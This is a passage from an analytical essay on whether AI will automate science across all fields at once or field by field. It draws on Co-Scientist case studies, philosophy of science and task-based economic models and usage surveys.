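Amodei's account partly supports a single milestone. The AI he describes would become able to think like a scientist in most fields at once, so those fields would share one date if the milestone is defined by what AI can do. But he expects the returns to intelligence to vary by field and task, so the date when research becomes much faster would vary too.

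The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, puts more weight on the number of researchers. He argues that a country that keeps training more scientists eventually has to recruit less able ones. He cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this has lowered the average ability of US researchers by 37 to 53 per cent. Running more copies of an AI, as Karnofsky imagined, would not lower quality in this way. Each generation of human scientists also has to learn more before contributing anything new, a problem known as the "burden of knowledge". An AI can absorb the literature quickly and identify open questions for people.

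These advantages would apply in every field. But Smith's argument depends on an AI agent being able to work as an autonomous researcher, and the dispute is over whether one system could do that in every science. Smith himself describes AI's scientific results so far as minor and preliminary.

Other heads of AI companies are at least as optimistic. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a "golden era" and Sam Altman of OpenAI on "the discovery of all of physics". Their companies sell AI, which is a reason to give their forecasts less weight than results.

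### Two results from Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is a better test of the view than AlphaFold, because it runs on a general-purpose language model, Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal, and AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and try to improve the best ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) calls the system general purpose but concentrates on three biomedical applications. It also reports that the hypotheses get better as the system uses more computing time, although this finding comes from automated evaluations, not experiments.

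The best-known result concerns antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how one family of superbugs spreads resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it gave him five ranked possible explanations, and the first matched his team's: some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them as "keys" to get into new host species. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

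Co-Scientist didn't test this explanation. Penadés knew that its first answer was right because his team had already done the experiments. The team had also published part of the answer in a 2023 paper on how these pieces of bacterial DNA take tails from viruses. Suggesting the remaining step, that the tails let the DNA cross between species, was still valuable. Google DeepMind says this suggestion would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to know that it was true.

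The second result concerns liver fibrosis, a form of scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat it. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist recommended three. The AI had the fairly specific task of looking for targets among the chemical changes that switch genes on and off. Experts then selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

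Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested the drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human cells. Peltz was one of the researchers, and several others worked for Google, so the test was not independent. Two of the AI's three drugs reduced fibrosis and encouraged liver cells to regenerate. Google DeepMind says neither of the drugs Peltz chose himself helped.

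The journal version, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, covers 25 drugs. Five worked, including three already known to act against fibrosis. One of the AI's two successes was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. It reduced one set of harmful changes in how cells package their DNA by 91 per cent, but that figure does not measure scarring.

Two of the AI's three candidates worked and neither of the other two did, but five drugs are a very small sample. If all five had been equally promising and exactly two worked, both would have been among the AI's three 30 per cent of the time by chance. The experiments also did not test the drugs in patients. Guan and colleagues blame the lack of treatments partly on the poor quality of earlier laboratory models of the disease, and only trials in patients can show whether drugs that work in the new organoids also work in people.

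### The weak step

The argument for a single date has five steps:

1. Research in every field involves the same kinds of thinking, such as proposing explanations, working out their consequences, choosing tests and interpreting the results.
2. This thinking is a form of search and reasoning, and one general ability can do it in any field, given the literature and data.
3. An AI trained on the literature of every field will gain this ability in all of them at about the same time.
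4. An AI that can propose good explanations and tests can also find out which explanations are right.
5. AI will therefore be able to automate every field at about the same time.

Researchers can test step 3 by checking whether AI's scores in different sciences rise together. Step 4 is the weak step, because a general ability to propose ideas doesn't include the ability to find out whether they are true. The two abilities are close in mathematics, where an AI can write a formal proof and have Lean check it. In the Co-Scientist cases, however, people did all the experiments.

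Google DeepMind largely accepts this. It says that the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening in most disciplines. For example, an agent may suggest a genetic change to reverse ageing in cells, but it can't confirm that the change works. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that when systems like Co-Scientist produce a hypothesis that is ready to test, people may mistake it for a discovery.

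Amodei answers that his AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has them carried out, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. In that sense it would find things out for itself. This is a good reply if AI can count as automating science while human technicians handle the samples. AI could then take charge of research in every field soon after it learned to think like a scientist in each one.

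But Karnofsky's definition of PASTA covers essentially all of the human activities needed, including the technicians' work, so when PASTA arrives depends on robots as well as reasoning. Google DeepMind says that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. Even if AI ran every field, some results would take much longer than others. An AI running a yeast laboratory might get a result within days, while one studying a burnt forest would still have to wait decades.

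## The view that automating science has no single meaning

Science may not be a single kind of work, which is one reason to reject a single date for automating it. An AI that ran a yeast laboratory and an AI that studied a burnt forest might have little in common except that people call their work science.

Games are a useful comparison for science. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no one feature is common to everything people call a game. Chess, football and patience resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, but robots still can't match professional footballers. People don't ask when machines "automated games", and the answer would depend mostly on which games were counted.

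Pascual-Alba and Navarro (2023), in *Hacking on Unity*, show that the word "science" can hide differences between fields. A headline announcing that science has found a possible route to an HIV cure sounds normal, but replacing "science" with "particle physics" makes it absurd.

The strongest case for this view is that the sciences differ in how they classify things, in the conditions under which their laws hold, and in the standards they use to settle questions, as well as in subject matter. If so, there would be no general "ability to do science" for an AI to acquire, only abilities to do particular sciences. Most of the arguments come from four philosophers, none of whom was writing about AI forecasts.

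### Money and physics

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, answered Oppenheim and Putnam's hypothesis that the laws of physics could ultimately explain those of every other science. His "special sciences" are the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. He accepted that every event they study is a physical event, but denied that their categories match any in physics.

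Suppose economists have a law that situations of kind A bring about situations of kind B. To reduce it to physics in Fodor's sense, scientists would need three more laws: one matching A with a physical kind, one matching B with a physical kind, and a law of physics connecting the two physical kinds.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. People have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could list them all, joined by "or", but the laws of physics aren't about kinds defined by such a list. The list would also have to include every form of money that anyone could ever invent.

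If Fodor is right, an AI couldn't derive economics from physics even with unlimited computing power. A perfect simulation of every particle in a market wouldn't show which movements were payments. The AI would have to learn each science's concepts separately, and it might learn some much later than others.

Sciences with different concepts do not necessarily need different abilities, because one mind can learn many sets of concepts, and language models already learn from the literature of every field. Part of the argument favours a general AI scientist. Fodor doubted that psychology would reduce to the study of neurons, partly because a machine with no neurons might have the same psychology as a living thing. If that is possible, a machine could have whatever general ability human scientists have.

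The philosopher Elliott Sober also criticises the argument. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, he says it does not refute the claim that physics can explain whatever the special sciences explain. His objection matters less for forecasts than for philosophy, since even Oppenheim and Putnam did not expect anyone to derive a person's behaviour from particles in practice.

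### Many ways of sorting the world

John Dupré went further in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* attributes three claims to him:

- There are always several ways to sort things into kinds. For example, one biologist may group animals by ancestry and another by what they eat.
- Large things, such as organisms, are as real as the particles they consist of, and have effects of their own.
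- No single method makes an activity scientific, so "science" is a family-resemblance term like "game".

If the third claim is true, it would be hard to test for a general AI scientist. Examiners would need a separate test for each science, and an AI that passed ten of them could still fail the eleventh.

Dupré's second claim is that what happens among the smallest parts does not settle everything that happens to the whole. If he was right, even a flawless simulation of every molecule in a patient could give the wrong answer about a drug, and no amount of computing could replace the trial. This goes well beyond the usual complaint that simulations are approximate, and it is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy objects that such conclusions rest on general metaphysical commitments that do not come from scientific practice.

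None of this limits how many methods one AI could learn. A child can be good at games even though games have no common feature, and an AI could likewise be good at sciences.

### A patchwork of laws

Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *The Dappled World*, argues that the laws of physics are "a patchwork, not a pyramid". In her view, regular behaviour depends on what she calls a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts shielded from interference. A ball falling inside a vacuum chamber behaves as the equations predict, but a banknote blowing around a windy square does not, and Cartwright doubts that any law covers its path. Most physicists would say that the laws hold everywhere and seem to fail only where too much is going on at once. Her critics reply that gravity acts on the banknote as much as on the ball, and that the wind just adds other forces.

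This dispute makes little difference to automation. An AI would have to drop the banknote and watch to find out where it lands, whether no law covers its motion or the calculation is too hard.

Cartwright's account of how people use laws matters more. In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the idea that people apply an abstract law just by matching its terms to concrete things. The engineers she has seen building lasers do not use physics that way. If she is right, applying a known theory in a new setting is itself research, and an AI that had mastered the theory would still have much to learn in each laboratory.

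Her view also suggests that AI might first take over fields where people have already built shielded conditions, as in the robotic yeast laboratory of Ross King's Adam, and be slower to take over work in forests and hospitals. But building such conditions may be a general skill, which an AI could learn once and use in many fields. Cartwright's evidence comes mostly from physics and economics. She says that biology and geology look, if anything, more open to her interpretation, but she does not examine them, so applying it to ecology is an extrapolation.

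### Several unities and several styles

Ian Hacking thought that people who speak of the "unity of science" treat several ideas as one. As Pascual-Alba and Navarro explain, he first separated two meanings of "unity". Something may have unity because there is only one of it, or because its parts fit together well, as in a concert. He then listed eleven claims that people make about the unity of science, including that there is one world, that there is one scientific method, that the other sciences reduce to a basic one, and that past attempts to unify theories have succeeded. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others, so even if there is one world, it does not follow that one machine could do all the sciences.

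Hacking still valued one kind of unity, in which parts fit together. One of his examples was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which was at first suitable only for metallurgy and later spread to cell biology. AI could connect the sciences in this way, as a tool they all use, without fully automating any of them.

Hacking's other contribution was the idea of a "style of reasoning". In *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, an essay he first presented in 1991, he borrowed a list of six styles from the historian A. C. Crombie:

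1. proving results from first principles, as the Greek geometers did
2. experimenting and measuring
3. building hypothetical models by analogy
4. comparing and classifying
5. analysing populations with statistics
6. explaining things by how they developed, as Darwin did with species

Induction and deduction are not on the list because people everywhere use them. A style is more unusual because it creates new kinds of statement that can be true or false. Before statistics, for example, nobody could have been right or wrong about the correlation between two quantities. Hacking concludes that each style sets its own standard of truth and that there is no higher standard by which to judge it.

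On this account, an AI that is excellent at proofs may be bad at working out how a language or a species developed. But the account gives no reason to expect AI to take over one discipline after another, because Hacking finds "only a very modest correlation" between styles and fields. Researchers use statistics in every kind of investigation, including some branches of pure mathematics, so an AI that mastered the statistical style would improve at part of the work in almost every field at once.

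Hacking also observes that one researcher is seldom comfortable working in more than one style. Psychologists, for example, often borrow statistical methods from "cookbooks", or run a software package without understanding the principles. This may only reflect how long people take to learn, and his account is compatible with one AI mastering all six styles. The number of styles isn't fixed either, since Hacking himself added a "laboratory style", in which researchers build apparatus to produce phenomena that don't occur without it, and another based on the algorithms of medieval Arabic mathematics.

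### What researchers on automation expect

People who study AI research systems have reached a similar conclusion. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey published in May, concludes that the practical limit on automated research is "strongly domain-conditioned", meaning that it depends heavily on the field. The survey uses five levels of autonomy, which differ in who does the work and who decides whether a result is right.

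| Level | Who does the research | Who decides whether a result is right |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People | People |
| L1 | People, with AI helping on limited tasks | People |
| L2 | AI does substantial parts, and people set the direction | People |
| L3 | AI coordinates most of the work, and people help when it gets into difficulty | AI in routine cases, under human supervision |
| L4 | AI, from start to finish | AI, subject to oversight and later audit by institutions |

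The survey puts Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist at L2 because people still have to judge its hypotheses. It also puts systems that write whole papers at L2, because automating more steps doesn't make the results trustworthy, and people still have to judge them. It predicts that higher levels will come first in computational and formal fields, where a program can easily rerun and check the work. Medicine, laboratory biology, chemistry and the social sciences have slower experiments, mixed kinds of evidence and, in some cases, ethical limits. AI has advanced quickly since May 2026, so the placement of particular systems will become outdated sooner than the reasons for the differences between fields.

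Tomašev and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say that progress may be "highly jagged", with fields that can check results by computer moving ahead of the rest. They argue that the gap between the cost of hypotheses and the cost of physical tests is widening, and they expect it to last unless somebody invests in more laboratories. Particle physics is an extreme case, because every AI with a new theory might need time on the same machine, the Large Hadron Collider.

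This argument is about the speed of research, and it would hold even if one AI had every ability a scientist could want. It is therefore good evidence that the sciences won't all speed up at the same time, but it doesn't show that they need different kinds of intelligence.

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, give a more detailed account of what resists automation. They identify four obstacles:

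- **Inputs.** Choosing a research question may depend on colleagues' opinions, the news and what funders want, much of which is hard for a machine to obtain or trust.
- **Computation.** The number of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of things a researcher could vary, so a program can't search them all.
- **Hardware.** Tasks such as recording from inside a living brain need advanced robots, and may be harder to automate than the thinking.
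- **Goals.** Researchers may disagree about which of two models is better, and a machine needs a definite goal.

Progress on one obstacle can ease another. Programs that look for equations in data used to rely on slow searches, but faster learning methods became possible once data cost less and computers improved. In 2024, when AI was much weaker, Musslick and colleagues called the long-term limits an open empirical question. The first two obstacles have probably shrunk more since then than the third, because better language models help with reading and planning but do not build robots.

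The same four obstacles apply to every science, though to different degrees. This counts somewhat against the idea that the sciences have nothing in common. If ecology and chemistry differ mainly in how strongly each obstacle affects them, it makes sense to compare them and to ask which of them AI will automate first.

### One brain, many sciences

People do topology, surgery and palaeontology with the same kind of brain. It evolved long before any of these subjects existed, so evolution can't have given people a separate ability for each. Different subject matter therefore doesn't prove that an AI needs different abilities. This is the best objection to the philosophical arguments, because one general learner could acquire the concepts, methods and styles of many sciences, as people collectively have.

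Defenders of this view reply that, besides a brain, people needed separate training, instruments and institutions for each science. Even a brilliant topologist can't become a surgeon by reading about surgery, and a surgeon also needs an operating theatre, a licence and patients who consent.

The part of this reply about training is weaker for AI, because developers can copy what one AI has learned into others. But an AI can't learn everything from text. Surgeons and field biologists also learn by handling things, and someone has to give an AI comparable experience.

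The argument about instruments is stronger. Musslick and colleagues report that automated laboratory equipment can cost millions of dollars and usually suits only one field. Materials scientists have been able to adapt relatively little from drug discovery, which is much more automated. Equipment that transfers poorly between two laboratory sciences will probably transfer even less well to fieldwork, such as research in a forest.

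Institutions also differ from field to field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how disciplines maintain themselves through professional bodies, university qualifications, funding and journals. An AI might not need the qualifications, but its results would still have to satisfy people with different standards, such as a medical regulator who may demand a trial or a mathematician who would accept a checked proof.

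So the brain is good evidence that one general ability could be enough for the thinking in every science. But it is weak evidence that AI will automate all the sciences at about the same time, because people with that ability developed them over centuries and at very different rates.

### Ambiguous, vague or staggered

People who say that "automating science" has no single meaning may be making any of three claims.

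The phrase may be **ambiguous**, with several distinct meanings, such as the capability, use and speed readings. Different views of the purpose of science can also make it ambiguous. Musslick and colleagues point out that an engineer may want only a prediction that works, whereas people in basic science often want to understand why it works. An AI that correctly predicted new materials in a way nobody could follow might have automated the engineer's task but not the theorist's. Forecasters can deal with ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

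The phrase may be **vague**, with one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "bald". It is unclear how much of the work AI must do and what counts as a science. Dupré's comparison with a family supports this claim. But a vague word can still be useful, since plenty of people are clearly bald. Choosing a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, is enough to make the phrase usable.

Or the phrase may name something real that arrives in some fields before others, as electricity reached American cities before farms. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. "Electrification" had a clear enough meaning, but a single date for it would have misled farmers. If so, a forecaster should give a date for each field, or the share of fields that AI will have automated by a given year.

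The evidence best supports the third claim. The phrase is ambiguous and vague, but careful wording can fix both problems. It can't change the fact that clinical trials take longer than proofs. The stronger claim, that the phrase means nothing, is hard to reconcile with the evidence for uneven progress, because anyone who says that AI will automate mathematics before ecology must mean roughly the same thing by "automate" in both fields.

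A list of dates still leaves one difficulty, which is that the list of sciences keeps changing. Researchers create new fields by combining old ones, as they did with quantum chemistry, and a list from 1900 would have left out molecular biology and computer science. A forecaster predicting when AI will have automated the last science therefore has to say whether fields that don't exist yet will count.

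## The view that research tasks, not disciplines, should be counted

New sciences keep appearing, but their researchers do much the same kinds of work as other scientists. An ecologist and a chemist both read papers, write code, analyse data and draft articles. A forecaster could ask how much of this work AI can do in any field, rather than when AI will master ecology. The order in which fields are automated would then depend on their mix of tasks. Ecology would come late because ecologists spend so much time collecting samples outdoors, even if thinking about ecosystems takes no special kind of intelligence.

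Labour economists already study ordinary jobs by their tasks, and *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) applied the idea to science. The method collects verb-noun pairs, such as "classify images", from AI papers and patents, and treats them as a list of what AI can do. It then collects similar pairs from each field's papers and compares the two lists to estimate how much AI could help that field. AI companies have since begun to estimate how much of their own research AI does.

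### Two fields with the same five tasks

Suppose research consists of five tasks, and the share of each task that AI can do is the same in every field. Two such fields are epidemiology based on existing health records, where researchers seldom collect new data, and soil ecology, where they spend half their time collecting it. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Share AI can do | Hours in epidemiology | Hours in soil ecology |
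|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80% | 20 | 15 |
| Designing the study | 50% | 15 | 10 |
| Collecting data | 10% | 10 | 50 |
| Analysing data | 90% | 35 | 10 |
| Writing | 80% | 20 | 15 |
| **All tasks** | | **100** | **100** |
| **Hours AI can do** | | **72** | **43** |

AI can do 72 per cent of the work in epidemiology and 43 per cent in soil ecology, even though it is equally good at each task in both fields. Perfect data analysis would add only 3.5 percentage points in epidemiology and one in soil ecology. If AI could instead do half of the data collection, its share of the work would rise to 63 per cent in soil ecology and 76 per cent in epidemiology.

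The two fields would still reach 100 per cent on the same day, because each needs all five tasks and, in this example, AI masters a task in every field at once. A strict version of the task view therefore leads back to a single date for complete automation, the day AI learns the last task. That conclusion assumes that "collecting data" is one task, which is hard to believe when it includes both downloading hospital records and digging up soil.

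### What scientists ask AI to do

Records from AI companies suggest that how much scientists use AI depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI model. Data analysis made up 48.1 per cent of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and 33.7 per cent of other sessions, but takes up an estimated 27.6 per cent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis.

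The study also compared Claude use with a score for how well AI could in theory do each task. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude two to four times as much on the highest-scoring fifth of tasks, relative to the time those tasks take. They hardly used it on the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical work. The scores are themselves a language model's judgments.

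Anthropic's economists then built scenarios for whole fields, in which current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that did every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. They present these figures as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

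In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji found a similar concentration on a few tasks. They examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

Usage is only a rough guide to automation, though. A chemist who asks Claude to fix a graph hasn't handed over the analysis. A scientist may also avoid using AI for a task it could do well, such as choosing a research idea, because she enjoys doing it herself.

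### A model with four stages

In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) express the task view mathematically. They divide research into four stages and illustrate them with a team looking for a drug that binds to a faulty protein.

1. **Question.** The team notices that no known molecule does the job. The chance of finding a question in a given period is α.
2. **Idea.** The team combines existing knowledge to decide what sort of molecule might work. The chance of success is βA, where A is the stock of existing ideas and β measures how well the team searches them.
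3. **Design.** The team proposes particular molecules. The chance that any one of them passes its test is γ.
4. **Testing.** Each scientist can do δ tests per period.

The expected number of successes per scientist is α × βA × γ × δ. Dividing this by A, the stock of ideas, gives the model's measure of scientific productivity, ω = αβγδ. Economists divide by A because they want to know whether a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a steady percentage rate.

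In this model, AI is a way of searching through combinations of ideas. Ten ideas can be combined in 1,023 ways and 20 ideas in more than a million, so no team can consider every combination. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations a team can usefully search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas. They made this assumption partly because models of combination otherwise produce explosive growth easily. The model's assumptions rule out an explosion in discovery, so the model can't show whether AI will cause one.

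The gain is easiest to see at the design stage. If only one molecule in a billion works, a random test will almost certainly fail. A generative AI model that has learned from similar problems might have a 5 per cent chance of finding the right molecule with each suggestion, so the team would need about 20 tests on average. AI can also help researchers come up with questions. In one study that Agrawal and colleagues describe, an algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make them look more like people whom judges release before trial. Human viewers then named what had changed. One feature they named was how "full-faced" the person was, which would have been hard to spot in the original photographs.

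To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a question each year and a 40 per cent chance of then finding an idea. One molecule in 200 works, and each scientist can test 20 a year. The team needs ten scientists to run 200 tests a year, and it averages 0.2 successes a year, or 0.02 per scientist. If AI improves the designs so that one molecule in 20 works, one scientist can do the testing, and output per scientist rises tenfold. But the team still averages 0.2 successes a year, because better designs don't produce more questions or ideas. Science as a whole speeds up only if the other nine scientists find something else worth testing.

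Agrawal and colleagues write a good deal about bottlenecks, but the four terms in their formula multiply, so a gain in one can offset weakness in another. Better designs, for example, can make up for slow tests by reducing the number of tests needed. This stops working once nearly every design succeeds, because γ is a probability and can't exceed 1. After that, only faster tests, or more questions and ideas, would help.

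The same four stages involve very different work in different sciences:

| Stage | Designing a drug | Explaining a phenomenon | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No known molecule does the job | A surprising observation | An unproved conjecture |
| Idea | A kind of molecule to search | A possible explanation | An approach to the proof |
| Design | Particular candidates | An experiment to test the explanation | The structure of the proof |
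| Testing | Measuring whether a candidate works | Doing the experiment | Checking the proof |

### Why the gains depend on who can use AI

A second part of the model explains why the same improvement in AI can help one field more than another. Agrawal and colleagues treat research as a long series of tasks, some share of which can be done with AI. Only "AI-expert" scientists, who know both their subject and how to work with AI, can use it. As AI becomes usable for more tasks, these experts take over those tasks from ordinary scientists.

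Suppose AI spreads from 30 to 31 per cent of tasks, and an expert is three times as productive as an ordinary scientist on the added tasks. In the model, research output rises by about 0.5 per cent if a fifth of scientists are experts, but by about 1.1 per cent if three-tenths are. When experts are scarce, each new task takes them away from tasks they were already doing well. This is what Agrawal and colleagues mean by nonlinear gains. It implies that training scientists and improving AI are worth more together than separately.

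They expect AI to help scientists, not replace them, because they think research will still need human judgement. By this they mean the ability to see which facts and possibilities matter, weigh conflicting aims, guess at causes and draw analogies. A chemist uses it to decide that a molecule is too toxic to pursue, or that an odd reading is worth a year's work. They think this judgement is hardest to imitate where data are sparse.

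This is mostly an assumption. Nothing in ω = αβγδ requires a person to supply the questions or ideas. Agrawal and colleagues don't rule out AI acquiring human judgement, and assume only that this will remain difficult for about ten years. They concede that AI systems that learn from examples might pick up knowledge that scientists can't put into words. They also discuss ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must guess a rule from two or three examples. AI models struggled to score above 9 per cent in early 2024, but by January 2026 the best scored 54 per cent on a harder version, close to the 60 per cent that an individual person scores. This progress suggests that AI could acquire at least some kinds of judgement in less than ten years.

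They cite better evidence for their view in a study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists, who checked and interpreted its predictions. However, AlphaFold does one part of the work, and a system that could also plan and interpret the checks might affect hiring differently.

### What scientists say has changed

*AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), uses a much larger collection of data. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, sorted three kinds of evidence by research task: about 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

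According to Axios' *Google* (2026), the 15 million interactions come from two weeks in April 2026 and cover people in every occupation. To find the scientific work, Codreanu and colleagues removed private and educational use, kept the occupations where research is most common, and then used another classifier to separate research from other work in those occupations. Scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict.

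Scientists mostly used language models for coding, general analysis and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things within a particular field. This partly supports the task view, because one system can help with writing in every science. But the need for specialised models suggests that some tasks are specific to particular fields.

The scientists surveyed thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking what AI had produced, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

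About 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These answers are consistent with AI having made the early tasks easier but having helped less with experiments. The fields differed, though perhaps less than one might expect. Nearly a quarter of all the scientists said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, compared with about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

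Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that he expects discovery to speed up most where researchers can test hypotheses by computer, though even there they may run short of computing power or good data. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of the time they saved on checking the AI's answers, which for them can mean doing the experiment in the laboratory.

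All the survey results are self-reports, and nobody timed the scientists. The researchers found them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google also sells the AI whose benefits the study measures. The study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many in the backlog are worth considering, but a longer backlog could mean that AI has made it easier to think of mediocre ideas. That possibility should be taken seriously because about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

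### Is an experiment the same task everywhere?

The most obvious objection is that two fields can use the same name for very different work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that automation becomes much harder with animals. If AI and robots could run every chemistry experiment, it would be misleading to count "running experiments" as automated in zoology too. The verb-noun method has the same weakness, since a surgeon and a geologist may both "remove samples".

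Desk work varies too. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. So even "analysing data" ranges from routine work to problems that only a specialist can judge.

Supporters of the task view can reply that the tasks should be divided more finely. "Running experiments" might be split into measuring liquids, operating a microscope, handling live animals and so on. Chemists and cell biologists both measure liquids, so a robot that does this well counts as progress in both fields. But as the tasks get narrower, fewer fields share each one. "Identifying mites in a soil sample" belongs more or less to one field, and a list of tasks that narrow would amount to a list of disciplines.

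The useful level of detail is somewhere in between and probably differs by task. Reading, coding and writing seem to carry over from one science to another well enough to count together, because scientists in many fields already use the same few language models for them. Physical work carries over much less, as suggested by the fact that automated laboratory equipment is expensive and has narrow uses.

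### Judgement that runs through all the tasks

Research tasks also have to fit together. A good scientist chooses a question based partly on what she has the means to test, and she may drop it halfway through designing the experiment if she notices a better one. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that real research goes back and forth like this and that their linear sequence of four stages is a simplification.

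Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to build an AI model that searches for porous crystals able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics thought the project lacked good judgement. They questioned whether the crystals it picked out would bind the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had meant to try out new techniques, not to identify materials conclusively. A checklist of research tasks would show that AI had done the design task, but not whether the designs were useful.

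However, research teams already divide their work. A professor may choose the question, a technician run the samples and a statistician analyse the results, and this division doesn't make the project fail. An AI agent that could do all of these jobs might even keep track of the whole project better than specialists who seldom talk to one another.

So the objection makes task counts harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that AI can't take over the whole bundle. An AI that can do 95 per cent of the tasks, one at a time and on request, may still be unable to complete a single project alone. If it lacks only the judgement that connects the tasks, AI could also go from finishing almost no projects to finishing most of them with little change in its task score. A forecaster who counts tasks should also record how many whole projects AI can complete.

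### Work that appears only after automation

Automation also creates tasks that were not on the original list. Some researchers now spend part of the week checking the output of language models, and more laboratories need a system for choosing among hundreds of plausible machine-generated hypotheses. The extra biologists laboratories hired after AlphaFold are another example.

Time spent checking AI's work can change the totals a good deal. In the invented example, AI could do 72 hours of work in epidemiology and 43 in soil ecology. If researchers spent a quarter of that time checking the results, they would save 54 hours in epidemiology and about 32 in soil ecology. None of the five tasks in the table includes this checking.

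One answer is to add checking as a sixth task and ask how much of it AI can do. Proof assistants already do most of the checking for formal proofs. Codreanu told Gamble that he doesn't expect the burden of checking to disappear completely as models improve, because clinical tests, repeated experiments and expert judgement are central to science. He expects people to remain involved at least in the short and medium term.

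But once forecasters start adding tasks, they need to decide when to stop. AI might automate 100 per cent of the tasks on a list fixed in 2026 while scientists were still doing work that the list left out. If the list kept growing, AI might never reach 100 per cent, even after it had taken over everything that a scientist of 2026 would recognise as research. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA fits the growing list better, because it covers whatever human work is needed to speed up science at the time. New tasks would count only while progress depended on people doing them.

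## The view that automating a few fields is enough

If a forecast counts research only while progress depends on people doing it, it may be able to leave out whole sciences. AI could perhaps transform the world without replacing any palaeontologists, ecologists or doctors. The fields would still differ as much as ever, but a forecaster would need to consider only the few that drive the change.

Karnofsky reached this position by conceding a point to his critics. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls full automation the weakest part of the series of essays that introduced PASTA. AI might manage only 99 per cent of what scientific and technological advance requires. For example, it might propose experiments it couldn't run, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. The missing 1 per cent could then delay the rest, and growth would be far lower than he had suggested.

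He raises two more problems. The experts whose forecasts he cited were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they may have been imagining slightly weaker machines, or ones that people don't trust with certain tasks. Even AI that could do everything might also have to wait a long time for the results of real-world experiments.

One per cent of the activities can take much more than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose a drug project has 100 steps and lasts ten years, and one of the steps is a six-year trial in patients. If AI did the other 99 steps instantly, the project would still last six years, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

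Karnofsky accepts the criticism as "about right as stated". He says people could keep some tasks, but only a small, limited set. He also admits that he hasn't spelled out how every necessary activity could become fast or automatic.

### Four technologies that could build one another

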